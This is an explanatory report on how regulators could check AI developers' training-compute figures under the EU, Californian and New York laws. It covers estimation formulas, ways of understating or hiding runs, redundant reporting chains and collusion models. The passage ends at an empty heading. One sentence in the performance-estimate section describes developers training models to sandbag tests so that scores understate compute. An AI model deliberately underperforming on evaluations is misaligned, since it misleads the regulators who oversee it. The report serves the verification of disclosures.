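# Redundant reporting chains for verifying AI compute and training-run disclosures

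## What do AI developers disclose about compute and training runs, and how could it be false?

In a redundant reporting chain, several parties report or certify the same fact, so the reader does not have to take any one party's word for it. Tax authorities and arms inspectors have relied on such chains for decades. In artificial intelligence, the fact is usually how much computing power a company used to train a model, and in most cases the company is the only source for that figure.

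### Compute, and why laws count it

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer uses chips to run examples through the model, measure the error in its output, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce that error, repeating the process many times. A training run is one continuous job of this kind. It consists of additions and multiplications, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. Leading models exceed 10^25 FLOP, which is a one followed by 25 zeros.

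Lawmakers use this total as a stand-in for how capable, and so how risky, a model is likely to be. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains why. More compute has tended to produce more capable models. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. More compute also costs more, so rules based on the figure fall mainly on rich companies. Finally, an outsider, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, could in principle check the figure without seeing the model's design, which is what makes redundant reporting possible.

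Compute is a loose stand-in for a model's ability. Each year, better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach the same ability, and developers now spend more of their compute on refining a model after the main run, where the link between compute and ability is weaker. Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best measure available before release. A law that uses it sets a threshold and imposes duties only for models above it, so a developer close to the threshold has a reason to care what figure is reported.

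### The EU: a figure for the regulator

Of the AI laws that the EU, California and New York have passed, only the EU's AI Act requires developers to state a compute figure. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider (roughly, the company that develops the model and puts it on the market) must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimates that training a model that reaches it costs tens of millions of euros.

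The notification rule, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52* reproduces in full, requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects developers to estimate the total compute before the large initial run begins, because they plan and reserve chips well ahead. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, they notify then; if not, they keep monitoring the total throughout development. The notice has to give the compute in FLOP to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the provider arrived at it. Erben and colleagues had wanted it to also include the number and type of chips, the expected length of the run and how heavily the chips would be used, but the guidelines do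 not list those items.

The total depends partly on which compute the definition includes. The Commission generally counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 artificial training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. The total excludes compute used for safety testing, for failed experiments that only taught the staff something, and for a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learned to imitate. Providers may choose how to estimate the total (the next section covers the formulas), as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%.

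A second duty covers more models but is less visible. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, on request. Under Annex XI of the Act, this documentation includes the computational resources used in training, the training time and the energy consumption. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, providers of openly licensed models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk. The same text allows the Commission to set measurement methods so that the documentation becomes "comparable and verifiable". The public sees none of these compute figures, only a list of the models with systemic risk and a summary of the content used in training.

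These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set dealt with safety, security and outside evaluation, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Neither set covered compute. A provider that answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine, and this would apply to a compute figure too.

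### California and New York: a threshold without a figure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations must therefore be reported to the EU but falls outside the Californian law. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and the results of their risk assessments. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

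None of these documents has to contain a compute figure. Each company calculates for itself whether a training run has passed 10^26 operations, and the statute does not require it to disclose the calculation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes a bargain in which companies design and disclose their own risk practices while public bodies gain the power to check their claims. Companies make no claim about compute for those bodies to check.

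New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Later amendments brought its text close to that of California's law. Like that law, it uses a 10^26 threshold and does not require developers to report how much compute they used. Singer and colleagues note that Illinois has a similar framework.

State laws create one crude cross-check. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn companies that litigants and regulators may now compare each compliance record with what the company told investors and customers. This comparison could catch a developer that reports a much larger training run to shareholders than to a regulator, but not one that gives everyone the same false number.

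### The federal duty that lapsed

The United States nearly required much more disclosure. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed companies to report on the training of very large models and on the existence and location of large computing clusters. It also directed US cloud companies to identify foreign customers who were training highly capable models on their machines. Developers and cloud companies would have reported overlapping facts from different records.

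In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make reporting by AI developers routine. The rule relied on the Defense Production Act and followed a pilot survey earlier that year, according to FedScoop's *Commerce proposes new requirements for AI developers, cloud providers*. Under the terms described in Sheppard Mullin's *Commerce Takes On AI* (2024), developers would report quarterly on any training run above 10^26 operations and any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. The bureau would then send questions, including some about activities planned for the next six months, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their theoretical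 peak, so the actual time would be some weeks.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the proposal never became a final rule. In September 2026 the broadcaster CNA found no single federal law specifically for developers of highly capable AI, and no broad requirement that they tell the public about dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm.

### How much of what developers publish can anyone check?

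The EU figures on training compute are confidential, and the state laws don't require developers to disclose any, so the public depends on what developers choose to release, which is not much. Erben and colleagues describe reporting training compute as unusual. Even Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, which they cite as a good example of technical documentation, leaves out full information on the training data and specific training timelines.

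*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) examined the quality of voluntary disclosure more broadly. It assessed whether an outsider could validate each of 61 claims, taken from 16 public documents by 12 model creators, using only the information released alongside the claim. The assessment used a six-field rubric designed to measure how reproducible a claim is. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The rest failed mostly because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully described the test procedure, or outsiders had no access to the setting in which the developer ran the test.

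Chaudhury presents the 21% result as a proof of concept, and the sample of 61 claims is small. Even if the claims were a random draw, the margin of error would run from roughly 13% to 33%, and a different rubric might sort them differently. The claims concern performance, safety and reliability, so the 21% is not a rate for compute figures. The other 79% are not necessarily false, but a reader cannot check them from the published material. *From Claims to Compliance*, a similar audit by Mahule from the same conference, judged 38.1% of 412 claims well supported. It used different documents and a three-point scale, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but in both audits fewer than half of the claims met the standard applied.

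A legal duty to disclose would not by itself prevent false disclosures. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which covers training-data disclosures, argues that the agencies likely to receive complaints about misleading disclosures lack the AI expertise to investigate them. It advises lawmakers not to require disclosures that nobody can verify unless they also build the means to verify them. The same reasoning applies to compute, although a single number is easier to check than a description of a dataset.

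### An understated run and an undeclared run

Erben and colleagues distinguish two ways a developer could mislead a regulator about compute. It could declare a run but understate its size, or it could leave the run undeclared.

A developer could understate its compute without forging a log. It could record the generation of training data as safety testing, which does not count towards the EU total. It could also report a low estimate that stays within the permitted margin of error. If it estimated 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, and the estimate would still meet the Commission's standard of accuracy, which allows a 30% margin. Such an underestimate could be accidental or deliberate.

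Understating compute helps a developer most when it brings the reported figure just under 10^25 FLOP, because the developer then does not notify the Commission. The developer records the low figure in its technical documentation, which the AI Office sees only if it asks. If the model has an open licence, the developer doesn't even have to keep that documentation. To the Commission, such a run looks much the same as one that nobody declared.

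An undeclared run is harder to investigate because there is no figure to check. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the provider failed to notify it, but only if it finds out about the model some other way. An investigator would have to start from the hardware and find out who controls enough chips for a run of that size and what those chips were doing. Some undeclared runs may also be lawful. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a company that trains a large model and keeps it in-house can argue that it doesn't have to notify the Commission.

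### Two forms of redundancy

Designers of reporting systems can add redundancy in two ways. One is layered certification, in which each level vouches for the report of the level below. For example, an engineer adds up the chip-hours from a run, the head of training signs the total, a vice-president certifies it, and the company's lawyers send it to the AI Office. If the vice-president lowers the number, anyone who compares it with the head of training's signed copy can see the change. But the extra signatures don't reveal a false total from the engineer, because each signer only vouches for the report they received.

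The other is the independent report, which a second party makes from its own records. Say a developer rents its chips from a cloud company and tells the regulator that a run took 8 million chip-hours. The cloud company, which has not seen that statement, reports from its billing system that it charged the developer for 12 million over the same months. The extra 4 million may have an innocent explanation, such as experiments or serving customers, but the regulator now knows to ask the developer about it. The regulator would not have known to ask if the developer had owned the data centre and supplied both numbers.

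## Can a compute figure be checked against the developer's other figures?

A developer that reports its training compute also keeps other records of the same run, such as how many chips it used and for how long, the size of the model, the amount of training text and how much electricity the data centre drew. These figures are mathematically related, so anyone with the chip records can estimate the run's compute, as can anyone with the model's size and the amount of data. If the developer has understated the total without adjusting the other figures, those estimates won't match the reported total. This check takes little extra work because it doesn't need a second reporter.

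### Estimating compute from the chips

The hardware estimate multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's peak speed is the most operations per second it could perform in theory. For Nvidia's H100, a chip common in large training runs, the European Commission's guidelines use 989 trillion. In practice, chips fall well short of their peak because they wait for data from memory and because some calculations cannot start until others finish. The share of the peak that they achieve is called utilisation, which Erben and colleagues put between 20% and 60% for language models.

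The peak also depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts operations equally at any precision. A developer that trained in 8-bit but entered the 16-bit peak, with the same utilisation, would report about half the true figure. For runs that mix the two, Erben and colleagues recommend using the 8-bit peak, which tends to overstate the total.

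### Estimating compute from the model

The parameter estimate needs no chip records:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in training. A token is a word or part of a word.

The 6 comes from counting the operations for one parameter when the model processes one token. In the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, the chip multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, also counts a multiplication with its addition as two FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to improve the parameters, needs two more multiplications with their additions. One carries the error signal back to the previous layer, and the other measures how much this parameter contributed to the error.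 These four operations bring the total to six.

A layer with parameters W and input x computes Wx in the forward pass. In the backward pass, it receives an error signal g and computes Wᵀg and gxᵀ. Each of these three products takes one multiplication and roughly one addition per entry in W. Training updates the parameters once per batch, and a batch can contain millions of tokens, so the update adds negligible compute per token.

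Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for any one token. If such a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, N is 40 billion, and a regulator who entered 600 billion would overestimate the compute fifteenfold. The formula also leaves out most of the compute used for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the same text. That compute grows with the length of the text.

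### Llama 3.1 405B, both ways

Meta has published enough about its Llama 3.1 405B model to try both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The parameter estimate is therefore 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Most of the training texts were about 8,000 tokens long, and about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens. Erben and colleagues report that a detailed count that accounts for these lengths gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the parameter estimate is only about 6% lower.

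The hardware estimate uses the 30.84 million hours of H100 time listed in Meta's model card and the 38% to 43% utilisation reported in its paper on the Llama 3 models. The hours come to 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. At peak speed, the chips would have performed 1.10 × 10^26 operations in that time, and at Meta's utilisation they performed between 4.2 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25. Meta used up to 16,384 chips. With all of them running, the training would have taken about 78 days, a normal length for a run of this size.

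| Method | Inputs | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × N × D | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Detailed count | The same, plus the lengths of the texts | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, Meta's utilisation | 30.84 million chip-hours at 38–43% | 4.2–4.7 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, assumed utilisation | 30.84 million chip-hours at 50% | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, usual range | 30.84 million chip-hours at 20–60% | 2.2–6.6 × 10^25 |

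The hardware estimate is 10% to 25% higher than the short formula's. Part of the gap may be time the chips lost to failures and restarts, which would add hours without adding training.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the number of tokens the chips process per second by the operations each token requires, then dividing by the chips' peak speed. The number of operations per token comes from the model's architecture, as it does in the parameter estimate. Multiplying the chip-hours by the developer's own utilisation figure therefore reproduces much of the parameter estimate. Without Meta's figure, a regulator might assume 50% utilisation, as the Commission does in its worked examples, and get 5.5 × 10^25. The chip-hours alone narrow the answer only to a threefold range.

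### The concordance test

Erben and colleagues propose that developers routinely submit both estimates so that the regulator can examine the ratio between them. Across 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough for both calculations, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The study also cites Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, which found that the two methods usually agree within a factor of two, even when the person estimating has to guess some inputs.

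A twofold gap can therefore arise even when the developer reports honestly, but a gap of more than tenfold would count as evidence that the developer had broken the rules. For gaps in between, which the study does not classify, the regulator could ask for the inputs to each estimate and look for the cause.

The study uses the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product) to decide whether a model is over the threshold. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the mean differs from each by a factor of about 1.18.

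These tolerances could let a developer make a run just above the threshold appear to fall below it. Suppose a run took 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer submits an accurate hardware estimate but understates the training tokens, which lowers the parameter estimate to 7.1 × 10^24. The estimates differ by slightly less than a factor of two, which is unremarkable. Their geometric mean is 9.97 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. For a run of 3 × 10^25, the parameter estimate would have to be about 3.2 × 10^24 to keep the mean under the threshold. The regulator would probably ask about a gap of more than ninefold, but the gap would still fall short of the study's standard for evidence of a breach.

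The test works much better on very large runs. If a developer used 2 × 10^26 FLOP and reported its chips accurately, it would need a parameter estimate below 5 × 10^23 FLOP to bring the mean under the threshold. The two figures would then differ by a factor of more than 400, which is too large to attribute to measurement error.

The choice of average can change whether a model near the threshold counts as over it. The study's main text uses the geometric mean, but its annex recommends the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the smaller number. For estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, while the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, which is under it. The Commission's 30% margin of error is also hard to enforce, because two honest estimates differ by 40% on average.

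The Commission did not adopt the double requirement, so a provider can submit a single estimate if it documents its assumptions and the uncertainty. The AI Office can request the inputs for the other method, but the guidelines do not make comparing the two estimates routine. More developers are reaching the range where this comparison would matter. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

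### Which compute counts

Two honestly reported figures can also differ because they cover different work. There is no agreed list of which operations count towards a model's training compute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, gave its view in an *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute (2024), and the Commission's guidelines followed in 2025. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), by Casper and colleagues, argues for a much wider count that includes everything a project used except resources that were already open to all.

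| Compute spent on | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | No rule | Counts, unless the data is public | Counts, unless the data was already open |
| Training a "teacher" model for distillation | No rule | Does not count | Counts, unless the teacher was already open |
| Discarded runs | Does not count | Does not count if only the staff learned from them | Counts |
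| Repeating calculations to save memory | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | No specific rule | Counts, except for training the models that score answers | Counts |
| Safety work | No rule | Testing does not count | Does not count if its only aim is to reduce risks to society |

Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", produces the largest differences. If the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the student took 8 × 10^24, the student is under the threshold by the Commission's rule, but its total is 5.8 × 10^25 by Casper and colleagues' rule. A developer that keeps the teacher in-house and sells only the student can argue, without falsifying anything, that it owes the Commission no notice for either model.

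The wider rule is harder to apply. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset for teaching models which answers people prefer. Its makers used 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute, so a developer that trained on the dataset could not add up all the compute behind it. There is also no accepted way to work out how much of a teacher model's compute a student model has inherited. Erben and colleagues propose counting the compute a teacher uses while it guides the student, but not the compute that trained the teacher. They would also leave out compute for reusable synthetic data, although they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals name synthetic data generation as part of training compute.

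The usual formula, 6 × N × D, can miss most of the compute used in reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Generating an attempt requires only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token. If the model generates ten tokens for every token it trains on, generation takes 20 operations per parameter and training takes six. A developer that applied the formula to the training tokens alone would report less than a quarter of the total.

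The ratio can be far more extreme. AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP searching for each move and only about 10^11 learning from it, according to Erben and colleagues. They would count both. The Commission's rule on synthetic data includes discarded samples, which also suggests counting all the attempts. For language models, this question used to matter little. The study estimates that one stage of refinement after Llama 3.1 405B's main run took about 1% of the main run's compute. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, though, the share used after the main run was about 20%.

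The rule for counting compute in combined models can change the total tenfold. Erben and colleagues imagine a developer that trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and joins them into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission includes the compute behind all the combined parameters, which gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model, which gives 10^25, though they acknowledge that developers could exploit this to hide compute.

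Every exclusion also makes the chip records less useful as a check. Chip-hours cover everything the chips did, and a hardware estimate cannot show how many operations went to each activity. Erben and colleagues therefore advised against excluding particular techniques, but the Commission's guidelines exclude several. A developer whose chip-hours suggest 2 × 10^25 FLOP can report 9 × 10^24 and say that the rest went to failed experiments and safety tests. Outside researchers face the same problem. To estimate what OpenAI had spent on training its released models, Epoch AI had to separate the runs that directly produced them from the company's other computing.

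Casper and colleagues want developers to submit itemised accounts. Developers would at least have to give a figure for failed experiments, which the regulator could compare with their other figures and their accounts for earlier models. A developer could also defend a low total on legal grounds. The guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. A developer with a narrower reading of "training" might honestly believe it had left nothing out.

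### Estimates from energy and performance

The regulator can also estimate chip-hours from electricity use. It takes the energy used during the run, subtracts the share used for cooling and other overheads, and divides the rest by the power each chip draws. It then multiplies the chip-hours by peak speed and utilisation, as before, to get the compute figure. Erben and colleagues suggest this method but give no margin of error for it.

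The error is at least as large as in the hardware estimate, because the regulator still has to know or assume the utilisation. The data centre's power overhead adds further error. Epoch AI cites an average ratio of total power to computing power of 1.14 for specialised AI data centres in the United States in 2023, compared with 1.43 for all data centres. A regulator who used the general figure for a specialised AI site would infer about 20% too few chip-hours. The power per chip is also uncertain, since chips draw less than their rated maximum while waiting for data, and the rest of the server uses electricity too.

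The source of the energy figure matters more than any of these errors. A meter reading from the electricity company would be new evidence. But the figure in the developer's technical documentation may be an estimate, and the AI Act allows a developer that does not know its energy use to base the figure on the computing resources it used. If the developer multiplied its chip-hours by the chips' rated power, a regulator who divides the energy figure by the rated power will get the same chip-hours back, even if they are false.

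Performance is more promising in this respect, because a regulator can run its own tests on a released model. It could then estimate the training compute from the results using scaling laws, which are statistical relationships between the compute used in training and how well a model predicts text it has not seen. That ability also predicts the model's scores on benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Erben and colleagues suggest using these estimates for spot checks and to identify models that perform unusually well for their declared compute.

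Erben and colleagues give no margin of error here either, and there is reason to expect a large one. Compute predicts average results over many tasks better than results on any single task, and refinement after the main run can raise scores with very little extra compute. They cite research in which a 1.3-billion-parameter model went from 45% to 68% on a set of school mathematics problems after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute. Earlier models had needed around 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. A regulator who estimated the smaller model's compute from the older pattern would have badly overestimated it.

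A developer can also make test scores understate a model's compute by training the model to do badly on the tests, a practice known as sandbagging. If a model scores suspiciously well, its developer can credit better methods, often correctly. An unusual score is therefore a reason to ask for records, but it cannot show that a particular figure is false.

### When the false figures agree

All these comparisons detect disagreement between figures, so a developer can defeat them by changing more than one number. For example, training a 200-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens would take 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP by the parameter estimate, which is over the EU threshold. On H100s at 40% utilisation, the run would need about 10.1 million chip-hours.

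The developer can falsify two numbers to bring the run under the threshold and still have every estimate agree. It reports 8 trillion tokens instead of 12, which lowers the parameter estimate to 9.6 × 10^24, and a utilisation of 27% instead of 40%, which lowers the hardware estimate to about 9.7 × 10^24. A utilisation of 27% is within the normal range. The developer reports its chip-hours truthfully, so the electricity use needs no adjustment and a cloud company's bill would match the developer's account. Tests of the model's performance are too imprecise to reveal a difference of this size.

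Asking for more detail would make such a story harder to construct. For instance, a utilisation of 27% implies a certain training speed, which should appear in the run's logs. But very large runs produce unwieldy logs. Erben and colleagues note that with 100,000 chips some piece of hardware fails about every half hour. They suggest that regulators consider accepting averages for the number of chips, the utilisation and the running time, which are easier to review than full logs, although a developer could also invent them more easily.

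Erben and colleagues concede that comparing estimates "would not allow for detection of fraudulent reporting". They write that direct verification would require the regulator or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

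## When does a second report add evidence?

A developer can make its estimates agree by adjusting two of its own figures together, so a regulator that suspects this needs a figure from someone else. That figure is evidence only to the extent that it would have come out differently if the developer's figure were false.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has understated a run. A cloud company then reports a figure from its own meters, and it matches the developer's. If the figures would match 95% of the time when the developer is honest and 20% of the time when the developer has understated the run, the chance of an understatement falls from 10% to about 2%. But if the cloud company copied its figure from a form that the developer filled in, a match would be equally likely in both cases, and the chance would stay at 10%. A regulator who didn't know about the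 copying would mistakenly lower it to 2%.

### Two chains and a common cause

A figure might pass through three certifiers in a row, such as a head of training, a vice-president and a lawyer. If each independently has a 95% chance of passing it on unaltered, and nobody corrects an earlier alteration, the reader has about an 86% chance (0.95³) of receiving the original figure. With ten such certifiers, the chance falls to about 60%.

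A second chain, with three different certifiers, could report the same figure. Each chain alters the figure 14.3% of the time, so if the chains are independent, both alter it about 2% of the time (0.143 × 0.143). The reader will still notice unless the two altered figures match. If they match one time in ten, a false figure gets past the comparison 0.2% of the time. The one in ten is a guess, and a legal threshold would probably raise it, because two dishonest certifiers who both want to bring a run under 10^25 FLOP may well both pick something like 9.5 × 10^24.

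Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. One executive may press people in both chains to report a lower number, or both chains may rely on the same faulty spreadsheet. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose a common cause accounts for 20% of each chain's alterations and changes both figures in the same way. It then makes both figures false 2.9% of the time. Each chain's figure is altered for other reasons 11.4% of the time, and these alterations coincide by chance another 1.3% of the time, so both figures are false about 4.2% of the time.

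That is only twice the earlier rate, but matching errors rise roughly fifteenfold, from 0.2% to about 3%, because a common cause puts the same false number in both reports. If the common cause reaches every chain, the rate of matching errors can't fall below 2.9%, however many chains the regulator adds.

So far we have assumed that the original figure is true. If the developer enters a false total in 10% of cases, both chains will pass it on and comparing the reports won't reveal the error, so a matching pair can't make the reader more than about 90% confident in the figure.

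| Arrangement | Both chains alter the figure | Both alter it and the results match | Chance that a matching figure is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chains, honest source | 2.0% | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| Common cause behind 20% of alterations, honest source | 4.2% | 3.0% | 96% |
| Independent chains, source false 10% of the time | 2.0% | 0.2% | 90% |

### Agreement is not accuracy

Computer scientists found a similar limit when they designed systems that keep working after some parts fail. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. The commander or any of the lieutenants may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order the commander sent.

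"The Byzantine Generals Problem" shows that, with unsigned messages, honest parties can be sure of reaching agreement only if more than two-thirds of all the parties are honest. With three parties, a single dishonest one can prevent it. If a developer gives a figure to a regulator and an auditor, and the auditor tells the regulator that it received a different figure, the regulator can't tell whether the auditor is lying or the developer sent two figures. With four parties, only one of them dishonest, the recipients can exchange the figures they received and take the majority. Tolerating m dishonest parties takes 3m + 1 parties in total, so tolerating two takes seven.

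Signatures remove the ambiguity. If nobody can forge or alter a signed message, the auditor can show the regulator the developer's signed statement. Two signed statements with different figures prove that the developer contradicted itself. Lamport and colleagues' method for signed messages works for any number of traitors.

The two-thirds rule is stricter than most compute reporting needs. It applies when several recipients, such as the AI Office and two state agencies, have to agree on one figure by talking to each other. A single regulator that receives every measurement directly needs only an honest majority. If there are three reporters and at most one is dishonest, the middle figure always falls within the range of the two honest ones. Finding three parties that measured the run is harder than combining their figures.

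Signatures would be easy to add and would expose a developer that gave different totals to different agencies, but not one that signed the same false total every time. Lamport and colleagues describe the same limit in computer systems. If an input device is faulty, their method ensures only that every processor uses the same bad value. They therefore recommend that a missile defence system have several radars as well as several computers. In compute reporting, the equivalent of an additional radar is a second measurement of what the chips did.

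### What makes two reports independent

A second report adds evidence only if it measures the quantity that the developer might falsify. A cloud company's billing system counts chip-hours however the developer describes the work, so the company's chip-hour figure is independent of the developer's. But the company may have no data on utilisation or the number of training tokens, both of which the developer falsified in the previous section's example.

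Separate pay matters because a reporter who is technically able to contradict the developer may still have good reasons not to. A developer can replace an auditor it hires. A cloud company whose largest customer is the developer could lose far more from a dispute than it would gain from an accurate filing.

The second reporter should face a legal penalty for its own false report but should not suffer if the developer's report turns out to be false. An auditor that approved last year's total doesn't meet the second condition, since exposing the same misreporting this year would raise questions about its earlier work. A cloud company in the developer's corporate group doesn't meet it either, because a fine on the developer would also cost the cloud company's owners.

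The order of filing also matters, even when everyone is honest. An engineer who calculates 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and then sees that the developer reported 9 × 10^24 will probably look for a mistake. The engineer may find a plausible adjustment, and is likely to stop looking once the two figures agree. A regulator can prevent this by collecting both reports before either party sees the other's.

These conditions are a useful test for larger designs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "largely independent" layers for checking how countries use AI chips. Three rely on hardware, and the others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to verify compliance on its own if fully built.

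The staff layers look less independent than the rest. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on how well those accomplices lie. A developer that tells only six trusted engineers about a run therefore weakens both layers. The hardware layers don't depend on those engineers in the same way, but they are mostly unfinished.

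### Paying the second reporter to agree

An independent reporter may not stay independent if the developer can reward them for agreeing. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyses this problem between a principal who wants information, a supervisor who gathers it, and an agent whom the supervisor watches. In one example, a worker makes parts and an engineer inspects a sample for faults. The owner sees only that the parts arrived.

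If the owner can observe every payment, a flat wage for the engineer is enough, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the two do best if the engineer reports few faults and they split the gain. The owner then learns nothing from the inspections and might as well not hire an engineer.

That is an extreme case. If the principal can observe a result that tends to correlate with the truth, it can tie the supervisor's pay to that result and get some honest information. An AI regulator has only weakly correlated results, such as electricity readings and a model's test scores. Tirole adds that hidden rewards are usually not money and that long relationships make them easier to arrange. Both points apply to cloud computing, where a favour could be a larger contract next year. Tirole sees independent, mobile corps of civil servants as one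 response, and a regulator could similarly rotate auditors between developers.

A supervisor can collude with an agent without lying. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cases where the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. A cloud company that agreed to delete its detailed usage logs every week could later truthfully tell a regulator that it had nothing to report.

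Heavier fines, an obvious remedy, also make an auditor's silence more valuable. In the model in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993), raising a manager's punishment raises the bribe the manager may offer the auditor, and so the cost of preventing collusion. The EU's maximum fine for an AI provider with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million, and a provider that expected to pay it could afford to offer an auditor almost that much. Kofman and Lawarrée also compare internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who are expensive but assumed to be honest. In practice, a regulator would have to establish that honesty.

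Kofman and Lawarrée's later paper, *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (1996), is about what a principal can do if every available supervisor would take a bribe. In their model, the principal sends two supervisors. If their reports differ, the principal rewards the one with evidence and punishes the other.

Suppose a false compute figure is worth €100 million to a developer. It won't spend more than that on bribes, so it can offer two auditors €50 million each. The regulator sets both the reward and the penalty at €60 million. One auditor's payoffs, in millions of euros, are then:

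| | The other auditor tells the truth | The other auditor lies |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0 | 60 |
| Lie | 50 − 60 = −10 | 50 |

Telling the truth pays better in both columns. To make both auditors lie, the developer would have to offer each more than €60 million, or over €120 million in total, which is more than the lie is worth. The reward also can't exceed €100 million, because the developer and one auditor could then profit by staging an exposure and sharing the proceeds.

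Sending two auditors to every run would be expensive. Kofman and Lawarrée show that the principal doesn't have to send the second one every time, but it must sometimes tell the second auditor that it is second, without letting the agent know whether it has done so. An auditor who knows that another has already taken a bribe can collect a reward for exposing it, and so demands a larger bribe than the agent can profitably pay.

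The mechanism fits compute reporting poorly as it stands. It assumes that supervisors observe the truth without error, but honest estimates of training compute can differ by a factor of two, so punishing one side of every disagreement would punish honest auditors. It also assumes that the supervisors don't communicate, and Kofman and Lawarrée acknowledge that collusion becomes more likely if the game is repeated. The few cloud companies that can host the largest runs deal with the same developers for years.

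In the model, the supervisor also cannot invent evidence against the agent. But a cloud company could inflate its usage records without the developer's help, so a large reward would let it blackmail the developer. The approach would work better for a question with an exact answer that both reporters can document, such as how many chips a developer rented in March.

### Reporters with interests of their own

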